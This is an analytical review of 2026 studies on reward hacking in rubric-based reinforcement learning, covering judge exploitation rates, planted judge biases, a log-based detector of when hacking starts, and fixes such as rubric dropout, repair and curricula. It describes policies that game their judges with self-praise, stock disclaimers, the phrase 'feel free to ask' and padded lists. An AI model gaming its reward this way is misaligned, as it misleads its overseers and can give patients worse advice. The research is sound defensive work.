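To measure how much of the policy's progress came from mistakes, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit as training went on. The exploitation rate is

$$E=\frac{\text{newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{all newly credited criteria}}$$

The rate is the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that are rejected by all three panel models. In medicine, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it rose from roughly 39% at the start of training to 65% by the end. With gpt-oss-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

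The rate can rise because real progress slows, even if the policy isn't getting better at exploiting the judge. Suppose the judge makes 40 random mistakes in every stretch of training, while the policy makes 60 real improvements in an early stretch and 20 in a late one. The rate then rises from 40% to 67%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge in medicine, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, although the training reward peaked much later. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that a judge with a fixed bias shifts every score by the same amount, so the bias can't make the gap between two judges grow.

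The scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, graded by GPT-4.1 with the physicians' rubrics, followed a similar course.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

After step 200, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge lost about a fifth of its gains (the team reports a quarter). It still finished well above the untrained model, so training with a weak judge helped overall, though it was less effective and eventually counterproductive.

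Larger policies had the same problem. The team repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. Both earned higher scores from the panel than the 7-billion-parameter policy, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

All these figures depend on the panel being right. The team checked it against medical experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria. The panel models had macro F1 scores between 79.7 and 80.9, while gpt-oss-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini 76.3. These last two judges differed by only about four points but led to very different exploitation rates. Checking a judge on a fixed set of answers therefore reveals little about how it will perform when a policy is trained against it.

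The large difference between the two judges is convincing, but the exact exploitation rates could be too high or too low. The team calls the rate a conservative lower bound on the hacking that humans would find, because it counts a mistake only when all three models reject the criterion. However, these unanimous rejections matched the experts' rejections with a macro F1 of 80.5, so some of the rejected criteria had probably been met. That comparison also used different rubrics and answers by older GPT-4 models.

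### Three kinds of judging error

To find out why the judge gave credit wrongly, the team had GPT-5.4 describe each exploited criterion in one sentence and a smaller model sort the descriptions. Most of the errors that kept recurring fell into three groups. For the parent of the feverish six-week-old, they might look like this:

| Error | Criterion | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | Urges assessment today and explains why fever is dangerous at this age | "Please have your baby seen today" |
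| Treating something implied as stated | States that the parent should not wait at home | "Fever in young babies can be serious" |
| Accepting a related idea | Gives 38°C as the temperature that counts as a fever | "A fever means your baby is hotter than usual" |

The grading instructions already required the judge to return yes only if an answer met every part of a criterion. They made an exception for examples, so an answer could meet a criterion containing "such as" by mentioning one of the items listed. GPT-4o-mini had trouble applying the requirement that an answer meet every part.

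In each row, the answer gets the same credit as a complete one but takes less effort to write. The answer in the second row is dangerous because a parent who reads that fever "can be serious" may still wait until morning.

Splitting a criterion that combines two requirements would remove the first error. The other two would be harder to prevent by rewording criteria, because they come from the judge grading too leniently.

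### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three leading models as a panel throughout training is expensive, so the team looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They gave the current policy the rubric, had it write an answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and measured how likely the same policy would have been to write that answer without the rubric. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, amounts to

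$$\Delta=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\Big(\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x,C)\Big)\right]$$

where $C$ is the rubric, $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\pi$ is the policy. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.2 without it, $\Delta$ is about −0.92. If training raises the second probability to 0.4, $\Delta$ rises to about −0.22. A value near 0 means that the policy writes much the same answer whether or not it can see the rubric.

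This works only if the answers written with the rubric stay good. They did in the medical run, where the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83, while the policy without the rubric never scored above 0.38. Rezaei and colleagues' self-distillation had relied on the same difference between answers written with and without the rubric.

In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, $\Delta$ rose, then stalled and fell. It peaked at the same step as the panel's score for the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and 75 steps before the panel's score for the one with 32 billion. Across the four main runs, the correlation between $\Delta$ and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The team also ruled out longer answers as the explanation for the changes in $\Delta$. Medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 times with gpt-oss-120B, yet $\Delta$ kept rising only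 with gpt-oss-120B.

Stopping at the highest $\Delta$ would have given a score at most 0.13 percentage points below the panel's best, while stopping at the highest training reward would have given one 0.45 to 1.81 points below it. The signal is accurate, but using it would have improved the score fairly little in these runs. It might help more in a longer run, where the policy has more time to get worse.

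$\Delta$ also can't detect problems that the rubric leaves out, because the answers it uses as a target come from the rubric. With gpt-oss-120B as the judge, $\Delta$ kept improving while the model's answers developed faults that the rubrics didn't cover.

### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

The team found those faults by comparing the final policy's answers with the original model's on 500 medical prompts. They used the policy trained with gpt-oss-120B, the judge that had made fewer mistakes. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of the prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

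The same models often gave opposite verdicts depending on whether they could see the rubric. On 304 (70%) of the 432 prompts where both methods produced a clear majority, the panel chose the trained policy when it could see the rubric and the original model when it could not.

Without the rubric, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
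|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained policy's answers covered more, but they were much longer and contained more errors. The direction of these changes was the same for all three panel models. A better training judge made the drop in overall scores smaller but did not eliminate it. In ratings from all four runs, the drop in medicine was 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and 0.95 with gpt-oss-120B. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

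The comparison without a rubric was not fully neutral, because the panel had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Rubric-trained policies tend to write such lists. Readers who share these priorities will find the result convincing, but part of the panel's preference for the original model came from the instructions rather than from its independent judgement.

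The correctness scale also counted the number of false claims, not the share of claims that were false. One or two errors earned a 5, and five or more earned a 1. An answer that triples in length at the same error rate will contain about three times as many errors and lose several points. A patient who acts on more false statements might well be worse off, but a drop of 0.85 doesn't show that each statement had become less trustworthy.

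### Why the answers grew longer

The team attributes this to rubrics that mostly rewarded including content. They had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what each one checks. About 90% of the weight was for content that should be present, and less than 9% was for correctness or leaving something out.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met by original model | Met by trained policy |
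|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has the right style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Leaves out unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Is factually correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Criteria for safety disclaimers showed the largest improvement, with the share met rising from about a quarter to 60%. Disclaimers are easy to produce because a sentence about consulting a healthcare provider fits almost any medical answer. Yet the panel's safety rating fell slightly. In the fever case, such a sentence could satisfy a criterion without conveying that the baby needs to be seen today.

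The imbalance is partly specific to these rubrics, because Li and colleagues deliberately left penalties out of *RubricHub*, but it would be hard to avoid altogether. A physician can list ten things that a good answer about fever should mention, but not every false, irrelevant or confusing thing an answer might add. Criteria that require a specific true statement do reward accuracy, though they don't deduct points for errors elsewhere in the answer.

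To test whether length, errors and rubric points rise together, the team had to allow for the difficulty of the prompts. Hard prompts lead to both lower rubric scores and more errors, which can hide a connection between higher scores and more errors as a policy trains. They therefore compared each prompt only with itself at eight points in training, using

$$\tilde x_{i,t}=x_{i,t}-\bar x_i$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is a measurement for prompt $i$ at point $t$, and $\bar x_i$ is that prompt's average over the whole run.

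Answers that met more of the criteria that reward inclusion tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost exactly zero correlation with meeting these criteria. This agrees with the earlier suspicion about the correctness scale. The policy made more errors because it said more. Meeting the criteria about correctness and unwanted content was unrelated to length.

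The same policy's overall decline was smaller on HealthBench prompts, at 0.24 compared with 1.02 on the other prompts. On HealthBench prompts where the panel had no rubric and reached a clear majority in both comparisons, it preferred the original model 57% of the time. The team suggests that the effect was smaller because HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with only about 76% of their weight rewarding inclusion. This can't explain the ratings given without a rubric, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the panel didn't see them. A simpler explanation is that the answers grew less, to 1.7 times their original length compared with 2.8 times on the other prompts.

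The team admits that these correlations don't prove that the balance of the rubrics caused the decline. Training on the same prompts with more weight on penalties could test this. They also trained each policy only once, so their error margins don't cover differences between runs. Language models did nearly all the judging, and even models from three companies could still share a preference, for instance for short answers when judging without a rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) accepts the diagnosis and proposes repairing rubrics before training.

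### Planting a bias on purpose

In the Scale AI experiments, the policy could exploit many different mistakes at once, and nobody knew in advance what they were. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one known bias at a time in a judge and watched the policy find it. They describe a judge's score as

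$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Hacking occurs when the average of $B$ rises during training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls. Normally, researchers can observe only the total.

In their test environment, called CHERRL, a second judge looks for a single feature and adds a bonus when it finds it:

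$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha b$$

Here $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score between 0 and 1, and $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The main experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.5, a very large bonus. If one answer about the feverish baby scores 0.7 on the rubric and another scores 0.3 but ends with "feel free to ask", the bonus raises the second answer's score to 0.8, above the first. CHERRL can therefore show what happens once a judge has a strong and consistent bias, but not how often real judges have one.

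The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks, using Qwen3.5-27B as both the biased and the clean judge. On each dataset, they tested four biases, which favoured certain words, a warm tone, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. In six of the eight runs, the biased reward kept rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell. The policy never adopted the warm tone on VerInstruct or the rigid format on HealthBench, probably because such answers were too rare in those runs for GRPO to reward.

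Reward hacking hurt performance on HealthBench. Ordinary training raised the policy's score from 42.8, the untrained model's score, to 47.4. Training with a bias for certain words raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bias for a warm tone only to 43.2. Rewarding self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Another benchmark, Arena-Hard, did not show this kind of damage. It uses a language model to compare pairs of answers. The policy that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the one trained on VerInstruct without a planted bias scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the comparing model also favors the hacked style.

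### Which biases a policy finds first

Wang, Hao and colleagues date the start of hacking to the point when the gap between the biased and clean rewards has passed a threshold and enough of the highest-scoring answers contain the planted feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result.

They expected a policy to find a bias sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good answers. To measure this, they compared the odds of the feature $F$ in answers that succeeded at the task ($S$) with the odds in answers that failed, using the first 60 training steps:

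$$\text{OR}=\frac{P(F\mid S)\,/\,\big(1-P(F\mid S)\big)}{P(F\mid \text{not }S)\,/\,\big(1-P(F\mid \text{not }S)\big)}$$

A value above 1 means that the feature is more common in successful answers.

| Prompts | What the bias rewards | Odds ratio | Hacking starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words ("feel free") | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
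| VerInstruct | Certain words ("empower") | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each set of prompts, a higher ratio goes with an earlier start. The idea is plausible because GRPO also reinforces habits that merely accompany good answers, even before the bonus has much effect.

The researchers' own figures contradict their claim that the pattern holds for other bonus sizes. With a bonus of 0.3, the three-part format had a higher odds ratio than "feel free" (0.88 against 0.79), yet the policy began to exploit the format at step 316 and "feel free" at step 133. The order also contradicts the pattern with a bonus of 1.0. These two biases come from different sets of prompts, which may explain the exception, but if the pattern holds only within a set, it rests on only three runs in each. How often a feature appears at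 the start, or how hard it is to produce, might matter more than its link with success.

Difficulty seems to affect how quickly hacking spreads once it has begun. In five of the six runs, the planted feature became much more common within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it used the favoured words every time and praised itself in 95% of attempts, but used the three-part format in only 66%.

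For medical training, this is a reason to worry most about tricks that are easy to write and already common in decent answers. Advice to consult a professional is one such trick, and disclaimers in the Scale AI policy's answers increased faster than anything else its rubrics rewarded.

### Finding the start of hacking in the logs

Ordinary runs have no clean score for comparison, so Wang, Hao and colleagues built a detector that uses only the training logs. It is a language model with tools for reading answers, calculating statistics and tracking its hypotheses. It is given the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not told what the planted bias is. It usually starts by comparing early and late answers to find a suspicious pattern, measures how common that pattern is at several points in training, and then searches more closely around the point where it starts to spread.

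The researchers compared it with Claude Code, a general programming assistant, and with a simpler monitor that has no tools and checks answers from 16 fixed points. The table shows the total distance between each method's estimates and the reference step.

| Method | Total error, in steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 of 6 |
| Detector with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 0 of 6 |
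| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 0 of 6 |
| Fixed monitor with Qwen3.5-plus | 217 in the runs it detected | 3 of 6 |

When both used the same language model, the detector's error was about 40% lower than Claude Code's, so the search method itself helped. Most of the detector's remaining error came from the three-part format, which spread so gradually that it had no clear starting step. The detector cost about five cents per run. The fixed monitor did no better when it could see the scores, probably because a habit such as ending with "feel free to ask" looks harmless until someone notices that nearly every answer has it.

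In the run that rewarded a warm tone, the detector's timing was off by only seven steps, but it wrongly described the problem as padding with commentary. A new criterion based on that description might penalise the wrong thing.

A more serious gap is that the researchers tested the detector only on the six runs where hacking had occurred. They also had two runs in which the policy ignored the planted bias, and ordinary runs with no bias, which they could have used to measure how often the detector raises false alarms. A laboratory would need to know this before stopping an expensive run because of an alarm. The researchers also ran the detector on finished logs, with one strong bias in each, while a real judge may have several weak ones.

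CHERRL also treats the ordinary rubric score as a stand-in for true quality. Two of its authors graded answers from 24 training steps by the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the judge applied the rubrics reasonably well, but it isn't evidence that the rubrics were complete. The Scale AI policy trained with gpt-oss-120B improved by its rubrics while its answers grew longer and made more false claims. By CHERRL's clean score, this would have counted as progress.

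## Dropping, repairing and staging criteria, August to November 2026

A shortcut is easiest to learn when the same criterion rewards it at every training step. The hacking studies of May and June had shown that models can exploit such shortcuts, and four papers over the following months tried to prevent this. The first drops criteria at random, the second repairs them before training, and the third directs training to the policy's weakest skills. The fourth adds criteria gradually and is the only one that reports beating physicians' prompt-specific rubrics on HealthBench.

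### Rewarding a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout*, an August paper mostly by Scale AI researchers, adapts dropout, a technique that switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network doesn't rely on any one of them. At each step, the method ignores a random share $f$ of a rubric's criteria but always keeps at least three. All rollouts for the same prompt keep the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

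In the fever example, a step that ignores the criterion on urgent assessment gives answer A five points, C eight, and B and D none. For that step, training favours C, which never mentions a doctor, over B, which does. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these distortions average out over many steps, and the full rubric's preferences remain. What dropout adds is noise, and for rollout $i$ its variance is about

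$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

where $\delta_{k,i}$ is the verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. The noise is greatest for an answer that owes its advantage to one heavily weighted criterion, so dropout should slow the learning of single-criterion tricks. But a correct emergency referral is also a single heavily weighted criterion, and the same noise would affect it. The paper mentions exempting some criteria from dropout as an idea for later work.

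In the medical experiments, Qwen3-8B trained on *RubricHub* prompts with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its HealthBench-Hard answers every 20 steps. Without dropout, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave the same answers rose to 72%. The table shows the average scores Claude gave between steps 400 and 600.

| Share of criteria dropped | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
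|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard score | 28.2 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 28.5 | 30.1 | 27.7 |

The paper recommends dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria, although dropping 40% barely beat dropping none. The best score during training was also almost the same with half the criteria dropped (31.5) as with none dropped (31.2). Dropout mainly slowed the later decline, so a laboratory that stopped training when the score peaked would gain little from it.

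Nearly every result comes from a single run. One medical setting, Qwen3-4B with half the criteria dropped, had two runs, which scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the same model without dropout. The paper's largest medical gain, three points, comes from the first run, and the second shows no gain. The science results are stronger, because dropout helped at all three model sizes, by up to seven points.

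Rubrics often contain several criteria for the same requirement, so a trick can survive if only one of them is dropped. If each of two near-copies has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped together only a quarter of the time. A variant that drops similar criteria together scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, but results were again inconsistent in the repeated setting, where the variant scored 2.8 points higher in the later pair of runs but 1.1 points lower in the earlier pair.

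### Repairing criteria before training

Dropout doesn't change the criteria, so any gaps between them remain. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to find such gaps before training begins. An attacker model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. One model checks that the answer earns full marks, and another checks that the fault is real. A repair model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the faulty answer now loses points and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three in a row bring no change.

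In one of their examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says the city is in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks until a repair adds the location. For the parent of the feverish baby, an attacker could write a calm reply about feeding and thermometers that never mentions a doctor, and the repair would add a criterion for mentioning one. However, all the criteria count equally, and a typical rubric had four or five, so leaving out the doctor would lower an answer's reward by only about a fifth.

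With repaired rubrics, a judge picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. Its accuracy was 70.1% with rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question, and 74.0% with the best rival method. When the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out the faulty answer, accuracy was 71.7%.

Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 requests from real users. Their rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though the margins varied widely. On AlpacaEval, with scores adjusted for length, repaired rubrics beat unrepaired ones by 6.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.7 for Qwen3-4B. The benchmarks covered general requests rather than medicine. Because the gains survived adjustments for length and style, the researchers infer that hacking decreased, but the benchmarks didn't measure it directly.

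### Directing training to the weakest capability

Even a complete rubric doesn't focus training on what the policy does worst. Also in October, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed Rubric-Structured RL in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*. The method looks for patterns in the criteria that a policy fails. For science questions, a language model sorted criteria from different rubrics into six shared capabilities, such as explaining mechanisms and assessing evidence.

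Before each update, the policy answers every question in the batch four times. The system combines the scores with the policy's record on other questions to estimate each capability as a number $S$ between 0 and 1. The shortfall is

$$h=\max\left(0,\ \frac{0.75-S}{0.75}\right)$$

so a capability at 0.45 has a shortfall of 0.4. The one with the largest shortfall becomes the target for that question. If the four answers show little or no success on it, the policy writes half of its eight training answers with a nudge towards the words it would choose if it had been told about the target. This resembles the temporary hints that Zhou and colleagues used, but the help depends on the policy's current weakness instead of a fixed schedule. The method also raises the advantage of answers that did better on the target than on the rubric as a whole, unless this would reverse a preference that both scores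 share.

The new method raised Qwen3-4B's score on ResearchQA, a test of research questions, from 64.5 to 71.9, while ordinary rubric training raised it to 69.4. Across four science tests, the new method's lead over ordinary rubric training ranged from 0.08 to 2.55 points.

The experiments don't explain that lead well. On a set of 128 questions, removing either the nudges or the adjusted advantages lowered the score from 55.4 to about 48.4. Ordinary rubric training, which uses neither, scored 54.3 on the same questions, so using only one seems much worse than using neither. In a separate check, nudged answers scored only 0.0017 higher than ordinary ones on the target capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is unlikely to account for the seven-point drop.

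### One criterion at a time

The fourth method changes what the policy is rewarded for during training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, University of Oxford and Microsoft, November 2026) starts with one general criterion and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. Training is one continuous run, without ORBIT's restarts.

The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. This setup needs no stronger model, reference answers or human ratings, but the model must judge better than it writes. Motwani and colleagues tested this on short fiction, their main subject. Qwen3-4B wrote several stories for each prompt, compared every pair, and picked the one that won most often. GPT-5.2 rated these picks above single stories more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger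 for Qwen3-8B.

In training, the policy writes $G=8$ rollouts for each prompt, and the judge compares them in pairs on one criterion. The reward of rollout $i$ on criterion $m$ is the share of comparisons it wins:

$$R_i^{(m)}=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} y_{ij}^{(m)}$$

where $y_{ij}^{(m)}$ is 1 if the judge prefers rollout $i$ to rollout $j$ and 0 if not. When $k$ criteria are active, the newest has weight $\tfrac12$ and each older one has

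$$\frac{1}{2(k-1)}$$

The total reward is the weighted sum. At step 230, three criteria are active. Suppose a story scores very well on the newest and about average on the other two.

| Criterion | Added at step | Weight | Comparisons won | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character depth and motivation | 200 | 1/2 | 6 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Plot coherence | 100 | 1/4 | 3 of 7 | 0.11 |
| Following the prompt | 0 | 1/4 | 4 of 7 | 0.14 |
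| **Reward** | | | | **0.68** |

Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in the group is always 0.5. The version of GRPO used here subtracts this average without dividing by the standard deviation, so this story's advantage is +0.18. With equal weights, the reward would be 0.62 and the advantage +0.12. At step 300, narrative tension becomes the newest criterion, and the weight on character depth drops from a half to a sixth.

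A comparison still produces a winner when nearly every answer meets the criterion, so GRPO always has a training signal. But if all eight replies about the baby clearly urge immediate assessment, the judge still has to prefer some of them, and it may do so for their length or tone. Because the average reward never changes, only an outside test can show whether the policy is improving.

### When a model can learn from its own judgement

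Motwani and colleagues work out when such a judge can help. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in true quality between two answers, and $q$ the probability that the judge prefers the better one. Taking the judge's favourite, rather than one of the two at random, raises expected quality by

$$\mathbb E\big[|\Delta|\,(q-\tfrac12)\big]=\mu\nu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average size of the quality difference, and $\nu$ is the judge's edge over chance, giving more weight to pairs that differ more. If answers differ by 0.2 on average and the judge is right 70% of the time, an edge of 0.2 over chance, the gain is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The researchers prove that an idealised training update, if small enough, improves the policy in proportion to the same product.

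Progress therefore stops if the policy's answers all become equally good or bad, or if the judge can no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones. Training does harm if the policy finds tricks that make the judge prefer worse answers, since $\nu$ is then negative. Changing the criteria before the policy has fully exploited them is meant to prevent this. But the judge itself never changes, so a bias toward long answers that affected its verdicts on every criterion would remain after each change.

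A second result supports judging criteria separately. Suppose a judge compares two answers on the whole rubric at once, and one criterion carries a share $\alpha$ of the weight. A close comparison then gives about $\alpha^2$ as much information about that criterion as a close comparison on that criterion alone, or about 1/169 as much with 13 equally weighted criteria. This result applies only to the information in the judge's verdict. The policy still receives one number that combines the criteria, which is why the newest criterion gets half the weight.

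### Why 100 steps

To choose the interval, Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion for 200 steps. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. This is direct evidence that a policy can overdo one criterion, and a sensible reason to switch criteria at about step 100.

The test is weaker evidence that 100 steps is the best interval. The average covers only a handful of criteria (four in the text, but five models in the graph's caption), all for fiction. Each criterion in the test also made up the whole reward, while in the actual method every criterion after the first starts with half. Overall quality might peak later when the criterion has that smaller share. The researchers don't compare complete runs with different intervals, and for HealthBench they halved the interval to 50 steps without a similar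 test.

### Results in fiction

After Qwen3-4B had trained for 1,300 steps on 200 prompts, three professional annotators compared its stories with the original model's. Each judged 500 pairs without knowing which model had written which story. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time overall and 61.5% for coherence, its weakest result. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, and their agreement was moderate after correcting for chance. Their preferences were not significantly linked to story length.

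The annotators didn't see stories from a model trained with an ordinary rubric reward, so their verdicts aren't evidence that the curriculum was responsible. GPT-5.2 compared the curriculum-trained model with one trained that way and preferred the curriculum-trained model 71.4% of the time. Ordinary rubric training levelled off within a few hundred steps, even after a search over nine learning rates, while curriculum training kept improving the model beyond step 1,000. Curriculum training also made the text less repetitive than the original model's, while ordinary training made it more repetitive and sometimes introduced stray non-English characters.

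Other judges rated the trained model less favorably. On a second fiction benchmark, Creative Writing Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the trained model's story over the original's in 59.2% of direct comparisons. But when Claude graded each story separately against a rubric, the trained model scored slightly lower than the original (40.0 against 40.8).

### Does the order of the criteria matter?

The fiction criteria run from basics, such as following the prompt, to refinements, such as voice and originality. Motwani and colleagues describe this as a teaching sequence. To test it, they also trained models with the criteria in three random orders. On FictionBench, the main fiction test, these models won 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% of comparisons with the original model, while the model trained in the planned order won 73.9%. Learning the basics first therefore seems unnecessary, and the researchers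 conclude that the benefit comes from changing the weights rather than from any particular order.

The results on Creative Writing Bench were less consistent. The three random orders had win rates of 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1%, compared with 69.3% for the planned order. By this measure, the run with the lowest win rate was barely better than the untrained model, but it was rated higher than the planned order on the benchmark's own scale. The order may matter after all, or the results may vary a lot between runs.

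Removing each of the method's two main parts separately gives a clearer answer for fiction. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each trained model to the original.

| Training | FictionBench | Creative Writing Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric reward | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Criteria added gradually, no pairwise comparison | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Pairwise comparison, no curriculum | 69.6% | 68.2% |
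| Both | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Most of the gain came from pairwise comparison. The curriculum added four points on FictionBench and one on the other test when the judge compared answers in pairs, but a negligible amount when it didn't. Giving the newest criterion half the weight wasn't essential, since equal weights for all active criteria still gave a 72.1% win rate on FictionBench.

The researchers also tried a form of dropout, removing random criteria from the ordinary rubric reward. This raised the FictionBench figure from 57.5% to 65.7% but lowered the figure on the other fiction test from 61.1% to 55.4%. Varying the criteria can help, but the gain doesn't reliably carry over, even between fiction tests.

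### Results on HealthBench

For medicine, Motwani and colleagues drew on HealthBench's rubrics and the reusable criteria from *Health-SCORE* to write 13 general criteria, including factual correctness and clarity. They trained and tested Qwen3-4B on separate parts of the full HealthBench, then did the same with the Consensus subset. The table gives the improvement over the untrained model, as printed in the paper.

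| Training | Full HealthBench | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| General criteria, ordinary rubric reward | +8.26% | +7.53% |
| Prompt-specific rubrics | +13.52% | +10.52% |
| General criteria added gradually, no pairwise comparison | +13.40% | +23.87% |
| General criteria added gradually, with pairwise comparison | +14.60% | +25.38% |

The researchers don't say whether these are percentage points or relative gains, and they omit the untrained model's scores, which would show which is right. They are probably points, because elsewhere the researchers write differences in points as percentages. They describe a fall from 73.9% to 55.7% as a reduction of 18.2%, and a rise from 12.1% to 40.0% as a gain of 28%. If the Consensus gain is also in points, the untrained model can't have scored above 74.6 on that subset.

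The size of the claimed gain depends on whether 14.60 means points or a relative percentage. In the planted-bias experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench. From that starting point, a gain of 14.60 points would bring the score to 57.4, while a relative gain of 14.60% would bring it to only 49.0. The lead over prompt-specific rubrics would be 1.08 points in the first case and about half a point in the second. Either lead is small enough to be chance on the full test, and the paper gives no margin of error for these results, so it is safer to say that the staged general criteria matched the prompt-specific rubrics there.

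That would still be notable, because earlier studies had found fixed general criteria inferior to prompt-specific ones, and the ordinary runs in this table show the same pattern. Gradually adding the criteria closed the gap. The method still depended on physicians, though, because its general criteria were based on the HealthBench rubrics they wrote.

The lead on Consensus is much larger, almost 15 points if the figures are in points. The test itself may partly explain this, because the 13 general criteria probably resemble Consensus's 34 general criteria more closely than they resemble the thousands in the full test. And if only a few of the 34 apply to a conversation, a prompt-specific reward based on them can take only a few values, so many rollouts will tie.

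### A different explanation in medicine

Pairwise comparison, the part of the method that mattered most in fiction, mattered least here. On the full HealthBench, the complete method beat the ordinary reward by 6.34 points, and the curriculum without pairwise comparison accounts for 5.14 of them. On Consensus, it accounts for 16.34 of 17.85 points. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria are easier to check. A judge can reliably score whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, but it needs to compare two stories to judge their plots reliably.

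This is plausible, but the comparison may mix two changes. In the ordinary reward, as the paper defines it, the judge sees the whole rubric and returns one score. The staged version adds criteria over time and also judges each one separately. The gain could therefore come from separate judging, which the argument about $\alpha^2$ supports, rather than from staging. A run that used all 13 criteria from the first step, and scored each one separately, would help distinguish these explanations. The table also lacks a run with pairwise comparison but no curriculum, the combination that did so well in fiction.

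Nobody tested other orders in medicine, where the order may have more serious consequences, and the paper does not explain the order it uses. In the last 50 of the 650 steps, clarity has half the weight. The other 12 criteria, which include avoiding harmful advice and recognising urgency, have 1/24 each. Suppose one reply to the parent wins every comparison on clarity and loses every one on urgency, while another wins every comparison on urgency and is average on clarity. If both are average on the remaining criteria, the first reply scores 0.73 and the second 0.52.

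Over the whole run, though, factual correctness receives about 20% of all the weight and clarity about 4%, because correctness starts alone and never drops out. Training still finishes on clarity. How much of the early learning survives the final stages matters for a medical model, and an overall HealthBench score doesn't measure it. Keeping a fixed minimum weight on the safety criteria would be a simple precaution.

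### The cost of comparing answers

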